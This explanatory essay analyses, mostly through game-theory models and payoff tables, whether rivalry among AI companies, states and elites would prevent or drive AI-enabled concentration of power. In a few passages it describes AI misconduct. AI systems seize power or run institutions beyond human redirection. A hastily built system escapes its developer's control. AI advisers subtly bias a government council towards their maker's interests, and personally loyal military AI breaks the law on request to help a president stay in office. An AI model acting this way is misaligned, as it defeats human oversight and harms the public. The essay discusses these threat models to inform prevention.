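# Elite rivalry and the coordination of responses to AI-enabled concentration of power

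## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

AI-enabled concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will leave a very small group of people making the important decisions, without effective checks on them. The field that studies it is small and young, and much of the disagreement within it concerns rivalry among the states, companies and individuals who currently hold power. These rivals might act together to prevent such an outcome, or might bring it about by trying to keep up with one another.

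The puzzle is that almost every powerful person would lose if a handful of people came to decide everything of consequence. Power today is unequal, but many people still share it. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no country accounts for more than about a quarter of world output and no company for as much as one per cent. Most heads of government, company leaders and very rich people would be outside the handful, so they have a motive to prevent such concentration and, unlike most of humanity, some means of doing so.

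They might fail because they don't understand the danger. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that her big worry is society losing its ability to understand what is happening, either because change comes too fast or because people who are gaining power obscure it. Rivalry can also make them fail, even if they do understand the danger. A head of state who sees where events are going may still judge that holding back alone would only let someone else take the power.

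### How AI could concentrate power

Rulers and owners depend on other people's cooperation. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Any of those people can refuse an order, leave, strike or talk to a journalist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that states living on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxes.

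AI could remove this dependence. If a company or an army replaces a person with an AI system that does the job as well and more cheaply, that person can no longer hinder it by refusing, and it no longer has a practical reason to care what they want. AI also lets money buy more. As Hadshar explains, a billionaire who hires people is limited by their particular skills, their unwillingness to do some kinds of work, and the difficulty of running very large organisations, whereas another copy of an AI system needs only more computing power. She adds that power would not concentrate if AI increased what everyone could do to the same degree. It concentrates because the rich can buy more AI labour and some groups have better systems than others.

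Many of the people whom AI could make dispensable are powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, says that dictators now rely on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, extend the point to companies, whose leaders rely on boards and senior executives. A general or a board member therefore has the same reason as a clerk to worry about becoming dispensable, and has more to lose.

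Automated AI research could concentrate power in another way. If one developer builds AI that does AI research as well as its human scientists do, that AI helps build a better version, which does the research faster, and so on. Rivals may start the same process a few months later. Whether that delay matters depends on the shape of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a toy model of two economies.

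Let the size of an economy at time *t* be e^(t²), which means that its growth rate itself keeps rising. Economy A is one unit of time ahead of economy B on the same curve. The ratio of their sizes is then

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

A is about 20 times the size of B at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. Had both grown at a constant rate, as e^t, A would have stayed about 2.7 times the size of B. So a small head start can become an enormous gap even though the laggard does everything the leader does. But B also stays exactly one unit of time behind, so A has to use its advantage within that interval to make it last. The model leaves out that B may shorten the interval by copying, buying or stealing A's methods. A decisive lead is an advantage large enough that rivals can no longer punish or catch its holder. The model shows how such a lead could arise from a modest one. It is not evidence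 that AI research will follow this curve, and 80,000 Hours allows that the feedback might be weak, or fade quickly enough for laggards to catch up.

Either route could concentrate power without the other. If five developers stayed level indefinitely, AI could still replace most workers, soldiers and officials, and a few people at the top of each organisation would hold the power those people used to have. A developer with a decisive lead might overpower its rivals while much of the economy still ran on human labour. Both together would be worse, because the leading developer would need neither allies nor employees.

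### The terms

An elite is a person or small group whose decisions direct a state, a large company or a great fortune. Examples include a president and the chief executive of a frontier company, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models. The term excludes states and companies themselves, because their interests can differ from those of the people who direct them. For example, a chief executive may gain from a merger that ends the company, and a president may gain from emergency powers that damage the country.

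Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Their definition of *extreme* AI-driven concentration requires more than great wealth. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power must severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

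A power grab is a deliberate and illegitimate seizure of control over an institution or a state. Power concentration is an outcome, and a power grab is one way to reach it. A coup in a moderately powerful country would be a power grab but would leave most of the world's power where it was. Power could also concentrate without a plot, if owners kept replacing staff with AI and governments came to depend on a few companies for revenue. People can disagree about what counts as illegitimate, since a leader who dismantles checks one at a time may never do anything that everyone recognises as a coup.

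Delegation means letting an AI system make decisions that a person or institution used to make, even if nothing changes on the organisation chart. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, draws on a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made in 1997 between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A minister who signs every order has formal authority. But if an AI system chooses which three options she sees and describes the drawbacks of each, much of the real authority has moved to the system, so counting the orders she signs will understate how far delegation has gone.

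Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues what the person or institution it serves wants. The definition says nothing about whether those wants are good. An automated army that faithfully obeys a general during a coup is aligned with the general. Solving alignment would thus remove one danger, that AI turns on its owners, and with it one reason for caution among would-be usurpers: 80,000 Hours notes that people seeking power may hesitate to use AI that they cannot trust. (Kulveit and colleagues also speak of economies and states as "aligned" when these broadly give people what they want, which is a different use of the word.)

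### What rivalry does

People who write about elites and AI make three claims about rivalry, and the claims appear to conflict.

One possibility is that rivalry blocks collective action. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain by acting together, but each has reason not to do its part. Every developer might prefer that all of them move carefully, while fearing most of all being the only one that does. Suspicion can make this worse. 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble for power, in which people who believe that everyone else is trying to consolidate power try to seize it first. If so, even a well-meant public warning carries some risk, because it could feed that suspicion.

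Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry drives each actor to delegate decisions to AI. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to faster and better AI decision-makers, and states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to lose ground to states that do not. The argument holds even if nobody has bad intentions, but only if AI decisions are good enough to benefit those who delegate and the penalty for waiting is large. They give reasons to expect both conditions but do not measure either.

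The remaining claim is that rivalry acts as a check, because competitors watch one another and each has reason to resist when another tries to take too much power. Stead and Hobbs note that challenges from rival countries or companies have often triggered changes of leadership. A ruler without rivals abroad would not face that threat. This is the hopeful reading of the puzzle, since the powerful would only need to defend their own positions.

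An invented case shows that all three can be true together. Two companies, Alder and Birch, develop AI of about equal strength, and one government buys from both. At each company, people spend three weeks reviewing every large training run. Both chief executives want both companies to keep the review, and they discuss a joint pledge, but neither can see what the other does in private, so the talks collapse. Alder then lets its AI approve training runs. Birch, which now takes three weeks longer on each run, does the same before the quarter ends. Government officials cannot keep pace with either company, so they have AI draft the safety rules. By this point, rivalry has prevented an agreement that both companies wanted and has led three organisations to delegate work to AI. That same month, Alder offers to run all of the government's military networks for a low price. Birch's lawyers object,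 a minister who has never trusted Alder reads the objection, and the government splits the contract, so rivalry has also prevented a large step towards concentrated power.

Judging rivalry therefore requires asking how strong each of its effects is and whether one undermines another. Suppose Alder's AI sorts the minister's correspondence. Birch's objection may reach her late, or in a summary that makes it sound trivial. If so, delegation will have disabled the check that rivalry provides. 80,000 Hours describes a similar fictional scenario, in which a government council relies on AI systems that all come from one company and subtly further that company's interests, so the council's members never get an unbiased view of what is happening. Or suppose Alder and Birch merge. The merger would remove the pressure to skip the review, but it would also remove the only company with a reason to object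 to the contract.

### Two endings that are easy to confuse

Power held by a few people differs from power held by no people, though both leave nearly everyone powerless. In the first case, a ruling family, a board or a single president directs AI systems that do the work of government and industry, and can still change course. In the second, offices may survive and ministers may still sign things, but decisions result from the interaction of AI systems and the organisations they run, and no person could redirect them. The second outcome could happen if AI systems seize power, or through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Gradual disempowerment could also stop partway, with a few owners and officials still in charge, and 80,000 Hours accepts that many scenarios would mix human and AI power. Researchers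 disagree about whether competition would eventually disempower the leaders too. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that it would if AI is aligned.

The difference affects the prospects for cooperation. If the likely outcome is rule by a few, elites have only a partly shared interest in preventing it, because an ambitious elite can hope to be among the few. All elites would lose under rule by nobody, so their interest in preventing that outcome is fully shared. Yet resistance to it may be harder to organise, because the danger comes from ordinary decisions that every elite is making, and rivals who watch each other for signs of a plot will find none.

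### The questions to answer

The present debate took shape in early 2025. In January, Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose influence without anyone seizing power. They argued that people would not necessarily notice and coordinate to stop this, because pressure in one part of society weakens the others, as when companies that profit from automation use the proceeds to shape policy and public opinion. In April, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Resistance by other powerful people matters to both accounts, and judging how likely that resistance is requires answering nine questions, in roughly this order.

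1. Who are the rivals, and what does each stand to lose, or hope to win?
2. Which collective action problem do they face? Rivals who would hold back if they could trust the others need different help from rivals who would cheat in any case.
3. How much safety or control does a race lead its contestants to give up?
4. Under what conditions does rivalry make an actor hand decisions to AI, and when does it make the actor more cautious?
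5. Would the leaders who delegate lose control along with everybody else?
6. Can rivals inside a country stop one of their number from taking it over?
7. Can an agreement among AI companies hold when each of them profits by breaking it?
8. Can an agreement among states hold, with no authority above them, and how would each check that the others were complying?
9. Would AI itself make such agreements easier to reach and to enforce, or harder?

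## Who the rivals are and what each stands to lose

The rivals are states, companies, and the people and factions inside them. Each level needs its own list of potential losses, because what benefits a state or a company may not benefit the people who direct it.

The rival states include the United States and China, where the companies at or near the front of AI development are based, and governments that have no such company but can offer or withhold markets, alliances and supplies. The rival companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China, and the firms that supply their chips. For each state and company, an assessor has to identify who directs it, who could remove that person, and who could refuse an order. These might be the president, the legislature and the generals in a state, or the chief executive, the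 board and the senior researchers in a company.

Every elite on the list faces four possible outcomes: it gains sole control, power stays shared among several centres that check one another, a rival takes control, or no human is in control. Most elites would prefer shared power to the last two, but they may disagree about the rest of the ranking. A chief executive who expects a comfortable retirement under a rival has more to fear from AI that no human directs. A general who expects a foreign victor to imprison him may see little difference between a rival's victory and uncontrolled AI, so he may accept a greater risk of losing control of AI in order to win.

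We can't predict what an elite will do from its ranking of outcomes alone, since its first choice may be out of reach. The prime minister of a middling country might want to run the world, but the realistic alternatives are shared power and control by someone else.

| Elite | Prospect of sole control | What a rival's control would cost | Likely attitude to sharing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of a leading state | Real, if the country's developers stay ahead and the president can direct them | The country's security and the president's own position | Depends on confidence in the lead |
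| Chief executive of a frontier company | Real, but several companies and a government are competing for it | Influence, though perhaps not a fortune | Favourable while the lead keeps changing |
| Head of a government without a leading developer | Almost none | National independence | Strongly favourable |
| General, board member or senior official | Little, except as a winner's ally | Office, and the ability to say no | Favourable, unless someone promises them a place |
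| Very rich investor | Little | Political influence, though wealth may grow | Divided |

### When a leader gains and the institution loses

Suppose a government is choosing AI systems to run much of its army. One version follows lawful orders from whoever holds office, and the other is loyal to the current president personally. Both fight equally well. The country is better off with the lawful version, which will serve the next president too and will not help anyone stay in office illegally. The president may prefer the personally loyal one. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state with personally loyal systems could cancel the next election, because those systems would break the law on request.

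The president's interest could also distort dealings with other countries. The president might reject an inspection treaty that would make both sides safer, because inspectors could discover the personal loyalty. The president might also accept a treaty that is bad for the country if the other government agreed to keep quiet about what it knew. Knowing what is good for a state is therefore not enough to predict what its leader will sign, even if the leader fully controls the state's institutions.

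### Do nearly all elites lose?

80,000 Hours claims that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most people who are powerful today. This is close to true by definition if we only count winners and losers. If ten people end up making the decisions that ten thousand now share, at least 9,990 of the ten thousand lose power.

But people have to choose before they know the result, and an elite with a good chance of being among the ten may think the risk is worth taking. A headcount also weights a backbench senator the same as a president. 80,000 Hours concedes that most of those who could gain from concentration are already very powerful and might obstruct efforts to prevent it. A few elites who expect to win could therefore affect the outcome more than thousands who expect to lose.

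A small model shows how good the chance has to be. Five contenders can divide power equally or fight until one has all of it. Let each contender's utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, be the square root of the share of power it holds. Going from nothing to a fifth is then worth more than going from four fifths to everything. If all five are equally likely to win, each compares

√(1/5) ≈ 0.447 from sharing with (1/5) × √1 + (4/5) × √0 = 0.2 from fighting.

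All five prefer to share. Now let one contender pull ahead. Fighting is worth exactly its chance of winning, so it refuses an equal division once that chance exceeds 44.7%. If its chance is 50% and the other four have 12.5% each, those four want an agreement more than before, and the contender whose consent they most need does not. (They could offer it more than a fifth, which raises the separate problem of how to divide the gains from agreement.)

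Agreement is therefore easiest while nobody knows who will win. Contenders act on what they believe about their chances, so overconfidence can prevent agreement just as a real lead can. If two of the five each think they have an even chance of winning, both will refuse to agree, and at least one of them will lose.

The result depends heavily on taking utility to be the square root of the share. If utility is the share raised to the power *a*, a fifth is worth (1/5)^*a*, and a contender refuses to share when its chance of winning is higher than that number.

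| *a* | How the contender values power | Value of a fifth | What five equal contenders prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A small share brings most of the benefit | 0.669 | Sharing |
| 0.5 | The case above | 0.447 | Sharing |
| 1 | Every extra share is worth the same | 0.2 | Neither |
| 2 | The last shares are worth the most | 0.04 | Fighting |

A person who wants comfort, safety and respect probably fits the upper rows, since a fifth of the world would provide plenty of each. Someone who wants to remake the world may fit the bottom row, because four others could still get in the way of a person who held only a fifth. There is some reason to expect such people among the contenders. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that seeking power probably accompanies traits such as a lack of empathy, so those who seize it may be a bad sample of humanity. They may also be unusually keen to have all of it.

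The threshold for refusing an equal division also depends on how many contenders there are and whether the fight could end without a winner. With only two contenders, an equal division gives each a half, and a contender refuses only if its chance of winning exceeds 70.7%. If there is a 30% chance that the fight ends with nobody in control, an outcome worth zero to everyone, then one of the five contenders refuses only if its chance of beating the others exceeds 64%. Fear of losing control of AI therefore makes front-runners more willing to share, and progress on alignment could make them less willing.

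What counts as sharing here would not comfort anyone else, since five contenders who divide all power among themselves have still concentrated it.

### How often the lead changes

If agreement depends on nobody knowing who will win, it matters how often the lead changes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. Over roughly the next two and a half years, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

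That count is of models, so it overstates how often the lead passed between companies. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1-mini took the record in September 2024 and OpenAI's o1 raised it that December. OpenAI had led for more than six months when Google DeepMind took the record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained it sixteen days later.

Still, the leading companies are close together. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI soon caught up with Anthropic through GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. Even the ranking at a given moment is uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

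None of this measures any company's chance of ultimately winning, because companies use some models internally that the public never sees, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a brief lead into a lasting one. But a chief executive whose rivals keep catching up has little reason to believe the chance that their company will win exceeds 44.7%.

The lead between countries is much steadier. Epoch AI found, in data through December 2025, that American developers had built every model at the front of the index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, because the United States has tightened access to chips and American companies have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. The article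 also gives scores from a different index, compiled by Artificial Analysis, of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The nine-month lag is a projection, and some measured lags are shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long such models take to match scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

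For now, open-weight models limit what trailing elites lose, since a government without a frontier company can run a model nearly as good as the best of a few months ago. But it needs chips to run many copies, and Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The American lead could make agreement between states harder while leaving room for agreement among American companies. Suppose officials in Washington give the United States a 75% chance of beating China. On the square-root assumption, those odds are high enough for them to refuse an equal division with China. But if four American companies are equally likely to win, each chief executive has about a 19% chance, or less if the government might take over the winner, so each should prefer to share. A president who could take over the winning company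 would have better odds than any of the four chief executives, but might leave office before the contest ended.

### Why elites might still fail to act

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi pressed Hadshar on why people who are still rich and influential wouldn't mobilise to stop a development that threatens them. Hadshar gave several reasons.

Courts, elections and social norms developed over centuries to restrain people working at human pace, and vast AI workforces might work fast enough to get around them. This applies most to a sudden power grab after AI has begun to improve itself, when there might be too little time to organise a response.

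Elites may also fail to recognise the threat. Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what large players are agreeing in private. An outsider might then mistake a permanent loss of power for the usual collusion among business elites. Public rankings of AI models help, but they cover only models that companies release, and nothing comparable exists for private deals. Elites will also have other concerns. Hadshar mentions the threat of war, unemployment and disputes about the rights of AI systems, any of which could seem more urgent. She grants that people would fight very hard if the danger were plain and nothing else seemed more pressing.

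She also points out that AI companies are trying to be first to build AI that matches people in every area, and that the United States is openly pursuing dominance, although none of them can know that they will win. They may be overconfident or value sole control very highly, or they may prefer to share but not trust the others to do so. We cannot tell which from their behaviour alone. Her comparison with existential risk has a similar weakness. She observes that elites are divided over safe AI development even though a catastrophe would hurt them too, but many of them may doubt that a catastrophe is likely, in which case they are not neglecting their interests as they see them.

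Hadshar's remaining reason is that the winners may be able to buy other elites off, and it is the one that most weakens the claim that nearly all elites have an interest in resisting. If automation makes capital enormously profitable, anyone who owns some could become far richer than today while losing all political influence, and she fears that many would accept the trade.

Suppose that losers in the model of five contenders keep a comfortable life worth 0.3 on the same scale, where they previously got nothing. Fighting is now worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 to each of five equal contenders, barely less than the 0.447 from sharing, and a contender refuses to share once its chance of winning passes 21%. A lesser elite who holds 1% of power today, worth √0.01 = 0.1, would gain by giving it up for the comfortable life. But the winner would have to keep providing that life, and someone who has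 given up all influence could not enforce the promise.

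## Which collective action problem the rivals face

Rivals who would all gain by holding back can fail to do so for several reasons, and a solution to one may not help with another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses payoff tables to distinguish these reasons. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Each cell in the tables below gives Alder's payoff and then Birch's, and higher numbers are better.

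### Three games about holding back

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would rather restrain together than race together.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alder races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch restrains, Alder gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So Alder races, Birch does the same, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists label the payoffs T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). The dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S.

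*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios built on such games, includes one in which a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones. A strict limit would keep rough parity and make accidental escalation less likely, but the minister's country would gain a decisive edge by accelerating while its rival complied. Even a minister who was certain of the rival's compliance would gain by cheating, so trust is not enough and the payoffs have to change. In the table, any penalty greater than 2 for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does.

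An assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, differs only in that neither company wants to race against a rival that holds back.

| Assurance game | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies might believe, for instance, that an AI system built in haste could easily escape its developer's control, which would make winning the race worth less. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because a company that expects its rival to race should race too. If Alder thinks Birch will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so Alder restrains if *p* exceeds one third. If restraining alone were worth −4 instead of 0, Alder would have to be more than 71% sure. The companies can coordinate without penalties, but each needs evidence of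 what the other is doing, and it helps if they can slow down in small steps that both can see.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both do worst if neither swerves.

| Chicken | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Alder races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A crisis between two governments could take this form if each threatened to put untested AI in charge of its missiles unless the other backed down. Each would rather back down than see both threats carried out. But a government that can prove it is unable to back down wins, so each has a reason to make itself unable to. If both do so, they get the outcome they most wanted to avoid. Time to talk before either side commits itself helps, as does a concession that lets one of them yield without humiliation.

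An assessor can tell these games apart by asking what a rival would do if it were certain of the other side's choice.

| | It would race against a racing rival | It would restrain against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| It would race against a restrained rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| It would restrain against a restrained rival | Assurance game | No problem: it restrains anyway |

The top left cell needs a further check, because two rivals who always want to race may also prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and an agreement cannot improve the outcome for both rivals. Whether rivals face a Deadlock can depend on how far ahead they look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which each player earns 2 in a round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely,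 so a single round is a Deadlock. But each unsafe round adds to the risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Executives who judged each product launch separately could miss a dilemma created by the whole series.

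### Which game fits AI

According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Amanda Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs anything extra. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman disagree about the most advanced systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be so dangerous that each state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which would make the race an assurance game. The disagreement is over whether T, the payoff from racing alone, is larger than R, the payoff from mutual restraint. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

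Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be to change the game between two states that can each pause or race. In their model, victory by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. When the states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If the loser gets nothing, then under their formulas the situation is a prisoner's dilemma when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, it is an assurance game. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

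*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only possible outcome; when it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back; and when it is high, they do not both race forever. Neither model establishes which range the real rivals are in. Both assume that the rivals face the same risk and know its size, whereas real leaders act on their own estimates. If Alder fears a catastrophe and Birch does not, Birch will race whatever Alder does, and Alder, knowing this, will probably race too, which is the same result as in a prisoner's dilemma.

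A leader and a laggard can also face different games. Roussel and colleagues find that a state with a large lead may pause while the state behind it races, because the leader can tolerate the delay and the laggard has little hope of winning otherwise. This is compatible with the earlier model of five contenders, in which the front-runner was the one to refuse agreement, because agreement there meant accepting an equal share of power. A pause lets the leader keep most of its lead, so it might agree to slow down even if it would never agree to share power.

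Public statements are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In all three games, a company gains when its rival holds back, whether or not it does so itself, so even an executive who planned to race would have reason to call for a slowdown.

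### Does it help that the rivals are few?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are more likely than large ones to provide themselves with shared benefits. Suppose a test that detects deception in AI systems costs $20 million to develop and brings total benefits of $100 million. If four companies share the benefits equally, each gains $25 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole test itself. If fifty companies share them, each gains $2 million and none would. Members of a small group can also see who has not contributed. On this reasoning, a few large AI developers should cooperate more easily than millions of citizens.

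The argument is weaker for restraint than for the test, because one company can develop a test for everybody, but its restraint protects nobody if another company builds the dangerous system. Everyone's safety depends on the least restrained member of the group, so a large member can't make up for the others by doing more than its share. A small group won't necessarily cooperate either, since the prisoner's dilemma above has only two players. Small numbers help when they make it easier for members to talk, watch one another and respond to cheating.

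Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. His preliminary working paper says that a coordination failure becomes a lasting trap if, and only if, five conditions hold:

1. Several independent actors make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the rest.
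3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone prefers universal restraint to a universal contest.
5. Obstacles such as secrecy or the lack of a common authority prevent enforcement.

The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, and the fifth rules out the usual solutions. Dasdan argues that transformative AI meets all five. He rates how strongly each condition holds, from 10 for low to 10,000 for extreme, and combines the ratings into an index by taking the fifth root of their product. AI scores 3,981, compared with 1,000 for nuclear security, partly because he rates the number of actors high for AI and low for nuclear weapons.

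He counts AI companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, and says their number is large and growing. This fairly describes AI development as a whole, but far fewer actors can build the next frontier model, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify their choice of two players on similar grounds, though they expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain.

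A longer pause involves more actors, because the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. A one-month pause might need the consent of only a few companies. A year-long pause could give many others time to reach where the leaders stopped, although they would still need enough chips and might progress more slowly with nobody ahead to copy. More people can also obstruct an agreement than direct the rivals. Tom Davidson imagined about 20 frontier companies and hundreds of senior staff, officials and owners when he set out the strongest case against his own optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

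For a short pause, then, Dasdan's high rating for the number of actors looks wrong. Changing it to low reduces the index for AI to about 1,585, which is still above the figure for nuclear security, so his conclusion depends mainly on the other ratings. These are his own judgements, and his third condition, that racing is the better choice whatever the others do, is the most doubtful. He argues that even the winner of a race can expect to lose by it, because it will probably deploy an unsafe system. If that is also true of a company that races while the others hold back, the third condition fails and AI resembles an assurance game instead. Dasdan could reply that a company racing alone would have time to be careful, but this saves the condition only if the danger comes mostly from haste.

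### Repeating the dilemma

Alder and Birch will face much the same choice with each new generation of AI models, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is below 1 if a company is impatient or if the contest might end before then.

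Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). A company that cheats gets T once and P in every later round. Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

Davidson relies on this kind of result. He doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would let competition disempower them, because only a few people would have to coordinate and they very likely face a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a stable cooperative solution. But permanent racing is also a stable outcome. The table below gives the total payoffs at δ = 0.9 when each company either follows the rule or always races.

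| | Birch follows the rule | Birch always races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder follows the rule | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Alder always races | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition has turned the dilemma into an assurance game that is very favourable to cooperation. Alder should follow the rule if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that Birch will too. On these numbers, Davidson's optimism is justified.

The numbers assume that the victim of cheating can always retaliate in the next round, which a decisive lead would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that a cheat gains such a lead and earns 5 for ever, a total of 50. Otherwise it gets 14 as before. Cheating is then worth

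50*q* + 14(1 − *q*) = 14 + 36*q*.

This is more than the 30 from restraint once *q* exceeds 16/36, or about 44%. (The resemblance to the 44.7% in the model of five contenders is a coincidence.) More patience raises this limit only slightly. The general formula is 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P)), which for these payoffs is 1 − 0.5/δ.

| Discount factor δ | Highest *q* at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
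| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 49% |

Restraint fails if cheating is more likely than not to bring a decisive lead, however patient the rivals are. With a larger prize, it fails at a lower probability. If a decisive lead were worth 10 in every round after the first, for example, restraint at δ = 0.9 would fail once *q* passed 20%. Fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier to sustain. Even a company sure of gaining a decisive lead would hold back if it saw more than a 40% chance that racing would leave everyone with nothing, because a 60% chance of 50 is worth 30, the same as restraint.

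Agreement also becomes fragile before *q* reaches the limit. Suppose that *q* is 40% and that a company gets nothing once its rival gains a decisive lead. Restraint can still last if both companies expect it to, but Alder now needs to be about 74% sure that Birch will show restraint, up from 6% before.

Davidson's remark is therefore most convincing for the danger he was discussing, in which leaders gradually lose influence through ordinary competition and no single act of cheating would win the contest. It is much less convincing for a race to build self-improving AI, where one act of cheating might win. The frequent changes of lead among companies suggest that *q* has been low so far, but it could rise quickly if AI takes over AI research. If everyone knew the date on which *q* would pass the limit, cooperation would fail before then. Nobody would fear punishment in the last round before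 that date, so everyone would cheat in it. That would remove the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date makes this problem less severe and acts more like a lower discount factor.

Dasdan rejects the appeal to repetition altogether, arguing that it requires patience, endless repetition and perfect observation. Repetition need not be endless, because the discount factor already accounts for the chance that the contest ends at any time. Imperfect observation is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are less willing to hold back when they can temporarily hide their capabilities.

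### Dividing the gains

One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied to Davidson that cooperation usually creates a bargaining game with no clearly correct way to split the proceeds. The tables so far leave out this problem because they fix each company's payoff from mutual restraint in advance.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, agree to limit the computing power they use, and the agreement is worth 10 in total. Each company's share of that value depends on how they divide the permitted computing power. Without an agreement, Alder expects 4 and Birch expects 2, which are their fallbacks. Each of the following divisions would leave both better off than no agreement.

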